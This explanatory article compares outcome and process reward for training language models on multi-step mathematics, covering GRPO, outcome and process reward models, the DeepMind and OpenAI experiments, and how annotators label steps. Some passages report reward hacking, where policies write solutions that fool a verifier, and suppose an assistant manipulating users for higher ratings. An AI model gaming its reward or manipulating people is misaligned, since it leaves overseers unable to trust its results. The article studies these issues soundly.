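# Rewarding Answers or Rewarding Reasoning: Outcome and Process Reward for Language Models, and Who Grades the Steps

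## What is being graded, and by whom?

Outcome reward and process reward are two ways of training a language model to solve problems that take several steps of reasoning. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most recent models write out their working before answering a mathematics problem, and researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while process reward depends on the quality of the steps that lead to it.

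Writing out the steps helps a model reach the right answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that the share of school word problems a mid-sized model solved fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to answer without intermediate steps. But a right answer doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct, because a model can make two mistakes that cancel out.

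### One round of training

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score, and changes to score higher. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies this to written reasoning. It splits a trace at its line breaks and treats each line as a step, with the final answer as the last step. The policy is the model being trained, which takes the problem and the steps so far and produces the next step. Because it draws its words at random, according to their probabilities, it can write many different traces for the same problem.

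Each round of training involves sampling solutions, scoring them, and making the text of the high-scoring ones more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, the policy wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions per round, 512 in all. For mathematics, a program found the final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, and compared it with the known one. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared the 16 solutions to each question by subtracting the group's average reward from each solution's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

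Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets a score, called its advantage, of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in solutions with a negative one, within limits that stop one round from changing the policy too much. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 of these rounds, and the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

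During those rounds, the reward was that model's only guidance on how to solve the problems, so what the model learned depended heavily on what the reward measured.

### The two rewards in symbols

Write x for the problem and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for the steps, with the final answer in sₙ. An outcome reward is a single number for the whole solution, R(x, sₙ), usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward is a list of numbers, one for each step:

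rₖ = r(x, s₁, …, sₖ), for k = 1, …, n.

The earlier steps belong inside the bracket because a step is rarely right or wrong by itself. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes an algebra solution with the line 5x = 6x − 14. The line is correct because it follows from the previous one, 5x = 2(3x − 7), but it could be wrong after a different line.

Training also uses the two rewards differently. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the earlier DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, tried both. With outcome reward, every token of a solution gets the same advantage. With process reward, the algorithm normalizes the step scores across the group of solutions, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps.

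Where no program can compute a reward directly, researchers train a second language model to predict it. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Cobbe and colleagues built an early ORM, which they called a verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to output the probability that a solution is correct. They acknowledged that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning and are still labeled correct in the training data.

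ORMs and PRMs differ in the labels they are trained on. Both can give a score after every step, as the ones Uesato and colleagues trained do. At each step, their ORM is trained to predict whether the finished solution ended in the right answer, so its score estimates the chance of reaching it. Their PRM is trained to predict whether all the steps so far are correct. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and they multiply these probabilities to score a whole solution, so ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60.

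### Where the terms came from

Cobbe and colleagues published their verifiers in October 2021. The slogan for the opposite approach came from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 post by Ought, a research organisation that was working on scientific literature review. Ought placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum, from those built on tasks a person can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, to those optimized end to end, with supervision of the final result. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the James Webb Space Telescope to illustrate trust in process. Engineers had no record of near-identical telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

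The idea predates the post. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces one line of its history through Holden Karnofsky, who cited Ought and said he got the idea mainly from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind then compared outcome and process supervision experimentally, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits them with coining the terms ORM (outcome reward model) and PRM (process reward model).

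Ought's idea of process supervision was broader than that of most later papers, because it covered the design of a whole system. A literature review, for instance, would become a fixed series of small jobs (clarify the question, find candidate papers, check each study for bias, discard the weak ones, summarize the rest), and people would supply demonstrations or feedback for each. Work on process reward models (PRMs) mostly lets the model write its reasoning freely and grades the steps afterwards.

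### Two separate choices

What is graded and who grades it are separate questions, though discussions of the subject often treat them as one. The grader can be an annotator (a person paid or recruited to label solutions), a model grader (a language model that reads a solution and scores it), or an ordinary program, and each can grade answers or steps. In the early experiments, the choice of grader depended on what was being graded. Lightman and colleagues could check answers automatically but saw no simple way to do the same for steps, so they hired people to check those.

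| Who grades | The answer or finished output | The steps |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Human workers' preferences among a storytelling model's outputs, which Nichols and colleagues used to train a ranker, as Cobbe and colleagues recount | PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, in which people marked 800,000 steps positive, negative or neutral |
| Model grader | The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, which scores only the final summary | The largest PRM of Lightman and colleagues, which labelled steps to train smaller reward models |
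| Program | The comparison with a known answer in *DeepSeek-R1*, or for code a run against test cases | A heuristic by Li and colleagues that matches the results of intermediate calculations as strings, which Uesato and colleagues tested |

Most practice rewards outcomes (the middle column). Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write that conventional alignment still largely uses outcome reward models (ORMs), and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses only outcome-level rewards.

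The rows are not fully separate, because one grader often learns from another. Human annotators cannot keep up with a training run. At 512 solutions a round, the 10,400 rounds of DeepSeek-R1-Zero come to about 5.3 million solutions, whereas the annotators of PRM800K labelled 75,000. So people label a sample, and a reward model trained to imitate their labels then does the grading. The original labels can also come from a program. The reward models in *DeepSeekMath* learned from labels derived from a check of the final answer. When a paper reports that "a PRM" graded the steps, the reader still needs to know where the PRM's labels came from.

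Real systems also combine these categories. DeepSeek-R1 is known for pure outcome reward, and its mathematics reward does depend on the answer. But DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. Its harmlessness reward model read the entire response, including the trace. Neither reward checks whether a step is correct, but both influence what the trace looks like.

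Programs can grade steps in several ways. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes R1-VL, which looks for expected keywords in each step. *DeepTool* (2026) scores the action a model takes at each step by its similarity to a reference action, and deliberately leaves the accompanying thought ungraded. In *Attention as a Compass* (2025), the program has the policy continue from several points in the trace and scores each point by the average accuracy of the continuations, without inspecting the step itself. Uesato and colleagues anticipated the ambiguity this creates in the word "process": someone who grades a step may be evaluating the step itself or deferring to how things turned out afterwards. In the second case, each step gets its own score, but the score is still based on results.

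### The face-mask problem

One short solution shows how much the choice of grader matters. Uesato and colleagues asked their model how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask two times each time he goes out. In the first line, the model correctly calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In the second, it wrote that he goes out "6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct final answer, 12. The researchers chose this as an especially bad example from a model whose reinforcement learning had rewarded only final answers. They use the term "trace error" for a solution that has a correct final answer but at least one wrong step.

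Any grader that checks only the answer gives this solution full marks, whether it is a program matching 12 against 12, an annotator with an answer key, or a model that sees only the last line. If some of the other solutions in the group are wrong, GRPO then gives the phrase about two days in a day the same positive advantage as the sound line before it. An ORM's score is harder to predict. Its training labels count solutions like this one as correct, but its output is an estimate, and the ORM of Uesato and colleagues agreed with step labels more often than with the answer labels it was trained on.

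The annotators who graded steps in the experiment had to mark the first step with a major mistake. Their instructions defined this as a step that states something incorrect, or one after which the model can't reach the correct solution without undoing it. The second line is a major mistake by the first criterion, since there are not two days in a day, but not by the second, since the model did reach 12. Every step from the first major mistake onwards counts as incorrect, so the three steps are labelled correct, incorrect and incorrect, and the right final answer is marked wrong.

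A program that matches intermediate results would probably miss the error, because 6 and 12 are the correct numbers. A program that scores each step by the answers its continuations reach would probably miss it too, because continuations from the second line would presumably arrive at 12. Both programs give process reward, in the sense that they score each step, but a grader can catch this mistake only by reading the sentence.

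Even then, training can penalize a correct step for mistakes that come after it. Suppose a PRM scores the solution accurately and, after normalization, gives +1 to the first line, −1 to the second and −1 to the final answer (the numbers are invented). Under the rule in *DeepSeekMath*, the tokens of the second line get −1 − 1 = −2, and the final answer gets −1. The first line gets 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the model becomes less likely to produce it even though its arithmetic is correct. Step scores reduce but do not solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result.

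### Picking samples and training on scores

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes the two main uses of reward models in this field. In best-of-N, a fixed policy writes N solutions, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the scores are the rewards used to update the policy after every round.

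The difference matters because a reward model makes mistakes, and training exploits them more than best-of-N does. Best-of-N can only pick from what the policy already writes, but with enough samples, some will score well for bad reasons. Cobbe and colleagues normally chose among 100 solutions, and found that accuracy rose with up to about 400 and then began to fall, which they attributed to solutions that fool the verifier. Training repeatedly shifts the policy towards whatever scores well, so it soon writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *DeepSeekMath* retrained its reward model along the way for this reason, and the later *DeepSeek-R1* used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, citing the danger of reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend).

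Much of the published evidence concerns best-of-N alone. Lightman and colleagues, often cited as showing that process reward works better, say they did not train their solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. They used the reward models only to select among its solutions. Their results measure how well a PRM ranks a fixed policy's solutions. Finding out what a policy would write after thousands of rounds of training on the PRM's scores would take another experiment.

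Uesato and colleagues tried both uses. For training, they had the policy write solutions, selected some, trained the policy to imitate those, and repeated the cycle. In Final-Answer RL, they kept solutions with the right final answer. In ORM-RL, they kept whichever of 96 solutions to a problem the ORM scored highest. PRM-RL worked line by line. The policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picked one, and the policy continued from there until it reached a final answer or had written 15 steps.

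## Does grading steps beat grading answers?

Uesato and colleagues compared these three methods with each other and with plain imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce human-written solutions. Rewarding answers alone produced about as many right answers as imitation, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues found that grading steps worked clearly better on harder problems. The two experiments tested different things, which accounts for some of the apparent disagreement.

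### Grade-school problems

All the models in the DeepMind experiment started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They worked on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of grade-school word problems, with 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

Uesato and colleagues started the model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate GSM8K's full human-written solutions, which run to hundreds of tokens per question. They count this as a process-based method because people supply every step. In the few-shot start, the model saw five worked examples in its prompt and had no other access to human reasoning. They then trained it with Final-Answer RL, which uses only the correct final answers, each one to four tokens long.

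At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the researchers took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. With a reward model, they weighted each solution's vote by its score, then kept the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

| Training | Selection at test time | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then Final-Answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
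| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then Final-Answer RL | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Few-shot, then Final-Answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then Final-Answer RL | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Few-shot, then ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |

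The best-known finding is in the first two rows. Answer-only training and imitation got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But trace error, the share of right answers that came with a wrong step, was 19.8% after answer-only training and 11.4% after imitation. The trace error figures are rough because raters often disagreed about whether a step was wrong.

This compares imitating people with checking answers, though, and neither method involves grading steps. The effect of step grading is clearer in rows that differ mainly in the reward model. When the imitation-trained model used the PRM instead of the ORM to choose among its solutions, wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 14.1% and trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%. When the reward models also guided training, the ORM did slightly better than the PRM on both measures. Its trace error was 3.4% against 3.8%, a difference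 of less than one solution in the 200 right-answer solutions that annotators checked per model.

Uesato and colleagues also built their PRM from the ORM. They had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, too few to train a PRM from scratch, so they trained the ORM further on those labels. The PRM had therefore already learned from answer labels on several hundred thousand solutions.

PRM-RL may also have been limited by its search method, which commits to one step at a time. When the researchers used the PRM to select steps this way at test time, final-answer error rose by about one percentage point. The first author looked at some of the failures and found that all 96 candidates for a step often made the same mistake, while 96 whole solutions varied more.

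Lower trace error had a practical benefit when the model could decline to answer. The imitation-trained model with the PRM got 14.1% of answers wrong, but only 2.7% when it skipped the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest. That is a fivefold reduction, and the ORM gave a similar one. For the model trained only on answers, the reduction was threefold. This may be because a reward model can use the correctness of the steps to judge how far to trust an answer, but Uesato and colleagues say this needs more investigation.

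They advise rewarding outcomes when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and supervising the process otherwise. For example, a student who needs an explanation isn't well served by a muddled one, even if it ends with the correct number.

### Why an answer grader learned to check steps

Starting from the few-shot model, ORM-RL reduced trace error to 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for Final-Answer RL. In both cases, an ORM trained on that model's own solutions chose the output at test time. Neither method used step labels. The result is strange because an ORM only estimates whether the final answer is right, so training on its estimates might be expected to do no better than training on the answer check itself.

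Uesato and colleagues explained this by examining the ORM's predictions on 162 solutions containing 913 steps. The predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time but with the answer labels only 77% of the time, even though the ORM was trained to predict answer labels.

Part of that gap arises because answer labels penalize correct steps that come before a mistake. Suppose a solution has three correct lines and then a slip that ruins the answer. The answer labels mark every line as wrong, while the step labels mark the first three as correct. A grader given only those three lines has no evidence of the later slip, so it will probably score them well and agree with the step labels.

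But the researchers also looked at the last line alone, where the whole solution is visible. There the two sets of labels differ only when a right answer follows a faulty trace. The ORM still agreed more with the step labels, so it had learned something about whether the reasoning was sound.

Their explanation is that a model can predict whether an answer is right in two ways. It can work out the answer internally and compare, or it can look for mistakes in the steps it is reading. They suspect that the second is easier to learn. The trace errors support this. Using the ORM to choose among the imitation-trained model's solutions cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so choosing right answers more often could not by itself explain the drop.

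They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so checking the steps is a good way to predict the result. In other areas, bad behaviour can improve the result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained to predict those ratings would not be trained to penalize the manipulation.

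A recent experiment supports both the finding and the warning. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model grader that writes out its checks, labels each step right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward was 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 otherwise, with no direct reward for the step labels. They tested the grader on ProcessBench, which requires it to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. After training on 3,200 solutions, a small model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A PRM trained on PRM800K, the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues, scored 56.5. That PRM was built on an older base model, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

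Writing out the checks seems to matter. Fan and colleagues also trained a closely related model with two older methods that learn step scores from answer labels without written reasoning. Even with 197,000 training examples, these methods scored 45.3 and 41.5, while the same model scored 63.8 with a prompt and no training.

They offer a mathematical account of when answer labels should teach a grader about steps. Write Z for the grader's written checks, Y for the true step labels, D for whether the solution is really correct, and R for the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing. Then

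I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much information the written checks add to R about which steps are correct. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the verdict before any checking. H_b(P_e) depends on how often the grader's final verdict is wrong, and is zero if it is never wrong. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if the grader knew which steps were correct.

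In mathematics the last term is small, because knowing whether each step is valid nearly determines whether the answer is right. If the verdict is also hard to guess at a glance and the grader usually gets it right, its written checks must contain information about the steps. The guarantee weakens when step quality doesn't reliably predict success. On a benchmark of software agents performing multi-turn tasks, the same training raised the small model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two benchmarks use different scores, but the gain is much smaller, as one would expect from Uesato and colleagues' warning.

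### Harder problems and many more labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI revisited the comparison in May 2023, using MATH, a much harder set of problems, and models fine-tuned from GPT-4. One fixed model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each reward model then chose one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer.

The PRM's choice was right for 391 of the 500 problems (78.2%), the ORM's for 362 (72.4%), and the majority vote for 348 (69.6%).

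The PRM was ahead at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution to a hard problem, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that the grader mistakenly scores highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, while the PRM's held steady. The PRM led at all levels of difficulty.

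People discuss MATH problems online, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. The researchers therefore also tested on 234 questions from recent exams, published after they had compiled the training data. The questions came from the American high-school Advanced Placement (AP) exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. Given 100 solutions to each question, the PRM picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

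The subject scores show that the ORM handled the change of material badly. It beat majority voting on the competition questions, by 49.1% to 32.8%, but did worse than voting on all three AP exams. In calculus, the ORM scored 68.9%, voting 80.0% and the PRM 86.7%. The PRM's large lead over the ORM on these exams is therefore partly due to the ORM's poor performance. In calculus, the PRM beat voting by only three questions out of 45.

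### Separating the grader from its training data

Lightman and colleagues point out two problems with their large-scale comparison. One is that the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of random samples. The PRM's consisted of mostly wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had scored highly, chosen because labels on such solutions should be the most informative. Because the ORM had more data and the PRM had more carefully selected data, it's hard to say how much of the gap came from the step labels.

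The other problem is that answer checking labels some faulty reasoning as correct. Lightman and colleagues think this may be worse on MATH than on other kinds of task.

Separating these effects would have taken far more human labelling than they could afford, so they let their largest PRM stand in for the annotators. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model, whose pretraining had used roughly 200 times less computing power than GPT-4's, and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three different kinds of label:

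- a check of the final answer
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which counts as correct only if every step does
- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first wrong one

Each small reward model then chose among 500 solutions to every test problem. The model trained on step verdicts did best at every amount of training data. Training on the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions also worked noticeably better than training on answer checks.

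Lightman and colleagues call the first two kinds of label outcome supervision and consider the second the fairer baseline, though they invite readers to decide for themselves. But a verdict that depends on every step judges the reasoning, even though it is a single number, so it isn't an outcome reward in the usual sense. Seen this way, the experiment found two separate benefits, one from judging the reasoning instead of the answer and another from showing where the first mistake was.

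They attribute the second benefit to credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling another one as wrong gives a reward model very little information, much less than labeling where the solution first went wrong.

The choice of which solutions to label also mattered. In a further small-scale test, the large PRM labeled mostly convincing wrong solutions, and each label was worth an estimated 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Selection probably contributed to the large PRM's lead in the main experiment, but the earlier small-scale comparison shows that step labels help without it.

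The large PRM was an imperfect stand-in. For example, it missed an error in a solution to a problem about Alice and Bob, who each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him, and moving either one makes the contents match, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the probability is 1/3. Mistakes like this would have misled the small reward models, but they can't have inflated the final scores, because those came from checking the chosen solutions against the known answers.

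### Can both results be right?

Lightman and colleagues think the main difference is the amount of step supervision. They trained on about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times the 9,856 that Uesato and colleagues had. In their small-scale experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many answer labels, which resembles the earlier tie. Step labels did better when both kinds were plentiful. They also used harder problems and a more capable model, but step labels helped the small models too, so the benefit doesn't require a model on the scale of GPT-4.

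The explanation is plausible, but neither team repeated the GSM8K experiment with 80 times the labels. Grading steps may also help less on GSM8K because its problems are easier and the ORM's scores there already seemed to reflect whether the steps were correct.

Uesato and colleagues write that answer supervision needs less labelling, but Lightman and colleagues describe Uesato's work as showing that process supervision needs less. They appear to be counting different things. Answer-only training needs a person to supply only a few tokens per question, while imitation needs a full solution. The PRM used step labels on only 1,560 solutions, but it started as an ORM trained on many more.

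The two groups also measured success differently. Lightman and colleagues judged each chosen solution by its final answer, so their 78.2% doesn't measure how often the PRM chose a solution with a right answer but a faulty step. Uesato and colleagues had people check solutions with right answers for faulty steps.

Above all, Lightman and colleagues only selected solutions and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), obscures this. It opens by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds as if the rewards had changed how the model reasons.

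This matters for both documents' larger claim that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, so a negative one means the safer method also performs better. The experiments show that step labels produce a better selector of mathematical solutions. But the claimed safety benefit, that a model trained this way would reason in ways people endorse, was a prediction about training that the experiments did not include. Other developers later had great success with answer-only training, which doesn't conflict with these results because choosing solutions and training a policy are different uses of a reward model.

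### Beyond the founding comparisons

Later theoretical work gives reason to doubt that answer rewards have any basic disadvantage. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The assumptions concern coverage, roughly meaning that the training data includes enough of the situations a good policy would meet.

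"Up to polynomial factors" means that the extra data needed may grow like some power of a solution's length, but not exponentially. The difference could still be large in practice. If the factor were the square of the length, a 20-step solution could require 400 times as much data. So the theorem is compatible with the advantage that Lightman and colleagues measured, but it suggests that better algorithms could reduce that advantage.

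The advantage may also depend on the subject. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that much of the evidence for PRMs comes from mathematics and similar areas. It tests ORMs and PRMs across 14 domains, comparing versions of each that output only a score with versions that write out their checks first. The score-only ORMs did as well as the score-only PRMs. The ORMs that wrote out their checks were the most reliable of the four kinds, while the PRMs that did so were not competitive.

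So step grading's lead on MATH doesn't carry over to every subject. But an ORM that writes out its checks, as the grader that Fan and colleagues trained does, may still be examining the steps. Its advantage could come partly from reading the reasoning, even without step labels.

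## How do people grade a reasoning trace?

People produced the step labels in the two founding experiments by reading solutions one line at a time. The two teams gave their labelers different rules, which shaped what each PRM learned to treat as a good step.

### Labelling a solution for PRM800K

An annotator working on PRM800K saw a MATH problem, its correct final answer, and a solution that a GPT-4-based model had written in separate lines. Lightman and colleagues asked for one of three labels on each line:

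- neutral, if the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it is easy to verify
- positive, if it meets all those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution
- negative in every other case

OpenAI's annotators had to rate a correct step negative if a reader couldn't easily check it. The written instructions allowed about 30 seconds to verify a step, and annotators were to reject one that needed pencil and paper. They could still rate an idea positive if it later turned out not to work, because OpenAI wanted its model to learn to recover from false starts.

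The progress rule separates positive steps from neutral ones, such as a line that restates the problem. Lightman and colleagues included the neutral label so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. Counting neutral steps as good worked best for scoring whole solutions, so the progress rule had no direct effect on those scores, although annotators had applied it to every line.

Annotators stopped labelling at the first negative step. In one PRM800K record, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20), and it wrote 16 lines. The annotator marked the first two neutral because they only set out a plan, and the third negative because it gave 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The annotator also rated a few alternatives to the third line but left the other 13 lines unlabelled. The job took less than five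 minutes.

Lightman and colleagues stopped there for two reasons. It kept their comparison with outcome labels simple, because both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. It also kept the labelling costs similar, because an annotator without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

The annotators had the final answer because it could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. They had no worked solution because one might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem.

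In an earlier version of the task, the model proposed several alternatives for each step and the annotator labelled all of them. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive one. If every alternative was negative, the annotator could write a step instead. The researchers abandoned this format after about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset, because the alternatives were often repetitive and annotators spent a lot of time on long, dull solutions with one neutral step after another. From then on, the model wrote whole solutions in advance.

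### One solution under two sets of rules

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators GSM8K's reference solution next to the model's. As with the face-mask solution, the annotators marked only the first major mistake, and every line from that point on counted as incorrect.

An invented solution shows how much the rules matter. The problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 200 that are not multiples of 3, and the correct answer is 13,467.

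| Line of the solution | PRM800K label | First-major-mistake label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The numbers from 1 to 200 add up to 200 × 201 ÷ 2 = 20,100. | positive | correct |
| 2. We have to leave out the multiples of 3. | neutral | correct |
| 3. The multiples of 3 add up to 6,633. | negative | correct |
| 4. So the sum is 20,100 − 6,633 = 13,567. | none | incorrect |
| 5. Answer: 13,567 | none | incorrect |

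Line 3 is true, but it shows no working, and most people would need pencil and paper to confirm it. A strict PRM800K annotator would mark it negative and stop before reaching the real error, the subtraction in line 4. Under the other rules, line 3 is fine because it is true and can still lead to the correct answer.

If line 4 had said 13,467, Uesato and colleagues would have counted every line as correct, but line 3 would still have been negative in PRM800K. A PRM trained on many PRM800K-style labels would learn to give unexplained leaps a low score, even in solutions with correct answers. Reinforcement learning with that PRM would presumably push the policy towards showing its working.

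The datasets also differ in how they treat the lines after a mistake. Under the first-major-mistake rules, line 5 counts as incorrect even though it copies line 4 faithfully, so the PRM learns to keep its scores low once a solution has gone wrong. PRM800K has no labels for such lines. This difference hardly matters when a PRM ranks solutions by multiplying its step scores, because one low score pulls the product down. It could matter more in a training method like *DeepSeekMath*'s, which adds up the scores of later steps.

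Some labelling schemes distinguish a new error from an inherited one. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models handle familiar puzzles, three evaluators split each step into a premise and a conclusion, then sorted the step into one of five categories. Line 4 would be a "deductive failure", in which a true premise leads to a false conclusion. Line 5 would be a "compounded failure", in which both are false. Another category, "fortuitous correctness", is a flawed premise that happens to lead to a true conclusion, as in the face-mask solution.

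Uesato and colleagues originally asked their annotators to correct the mistaken step as well as mark it. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had been following a different valid approach, the kind of bias that Lightman and colleagues wanted to avoid. Others gave the result of a calculation before the calculation, which is difficult for a model that writes one token at a time. The researchers also had no easy way to measure agreement between corrections, so they dropped the request.

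### Choosing which solutions to label

Most of the solutions in PRM800K had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best PRM at the time. That PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, so step labels could correct it. Lightman and colleagues collected this part of the data in ten batches and retrained the PRM between batches, so each batch targeted the latest version's mistakes.

As a result, only 14.2% of the dataset's solutions reach the correct answer. But 73.1% of its labelled steps are correct, because a wrong solution often starts with several correct steps.

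The estimate that this kind of selection makes a label 2.6 times as valuable comes from the small-scale test in which the large PRM replaced the human annotators. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then built training sets that were 80% the highest-rated wrong solutions and 20% the highest-rated of the remaining solutions. They compared how fast performance improved with more data under this method and under random selection.

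The largest of these training sets did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because taking 200 of the 1,000 solutions left too little variety. The researchers also tried retraining the small PRM along the way, as they had with the human annotators, but the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They didn't test these choices with human labels, so the 2.6 figure is at best a rough guide to how much selection helped when people did the labeling.

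Uesato and colleagues used a simpler filter, selecting problems on which their imitation-trained model's majority-vote answer was wrong. People then labeled three of the model's solutions to each problem.

### Screening the annotators

Many applicants for this work can't do it reliably. Uesato and colleagues tested candidates on four solutions in which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to label at least three of the four correctly, and 21 of the 91 passed. The researchers later gave 20% of the training problems to two annotators each and threw out all the work of four people whose agreement rate was below 75%. They also removed problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous. In total, they discarded about 20% of the data, leaving 1,560 solutions.

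For the main phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues screened candidate annotators with 30 questions on which researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Candidates had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Each batch of work then included 10 to 20 more test problems, mixed at random with the regular ones. The researchers used the results to remove annotators whose quality had slipped too far and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

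Of the two continuing checks, comparing annotators with each other exposes the careless ones but can miss a misunderstanding that most of them share. Comparing annotators with the researchers would catch that misunderstanding, but it also trains them to share any mistaken view the researchers hold.

PRM800K contains 1,085,590 raw labels on 101,599 solutions. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions because it excludes labels used for quality control and labels from tasks that the annotator was unable to complete.

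### What expert labels cost

Newer models attempt much harder problems, and their solutions take far longer to grade. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected step labels for 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, which contain 1,860 steps in total. The dataset is for testing automatic graders and is far smaller than PRM800K.

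The researchers worked with Turing, a company that employs mathematical experts. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One person graded each solution and others reviewed it in three more rounds. Grading took 90 minutes on average and review took 63. The longest solution needed up to four hours.

The project took more than 500 hours of labour, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. At the same rate per solution, the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would take nearly 190,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work for one person.

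The cost in money is harder to establish. Pandit and colleagues report annotation hours but no rates of pay. Uesato and colleagues mention DeepMind's policy of paying at least participants' local living wage, but they give no amount.

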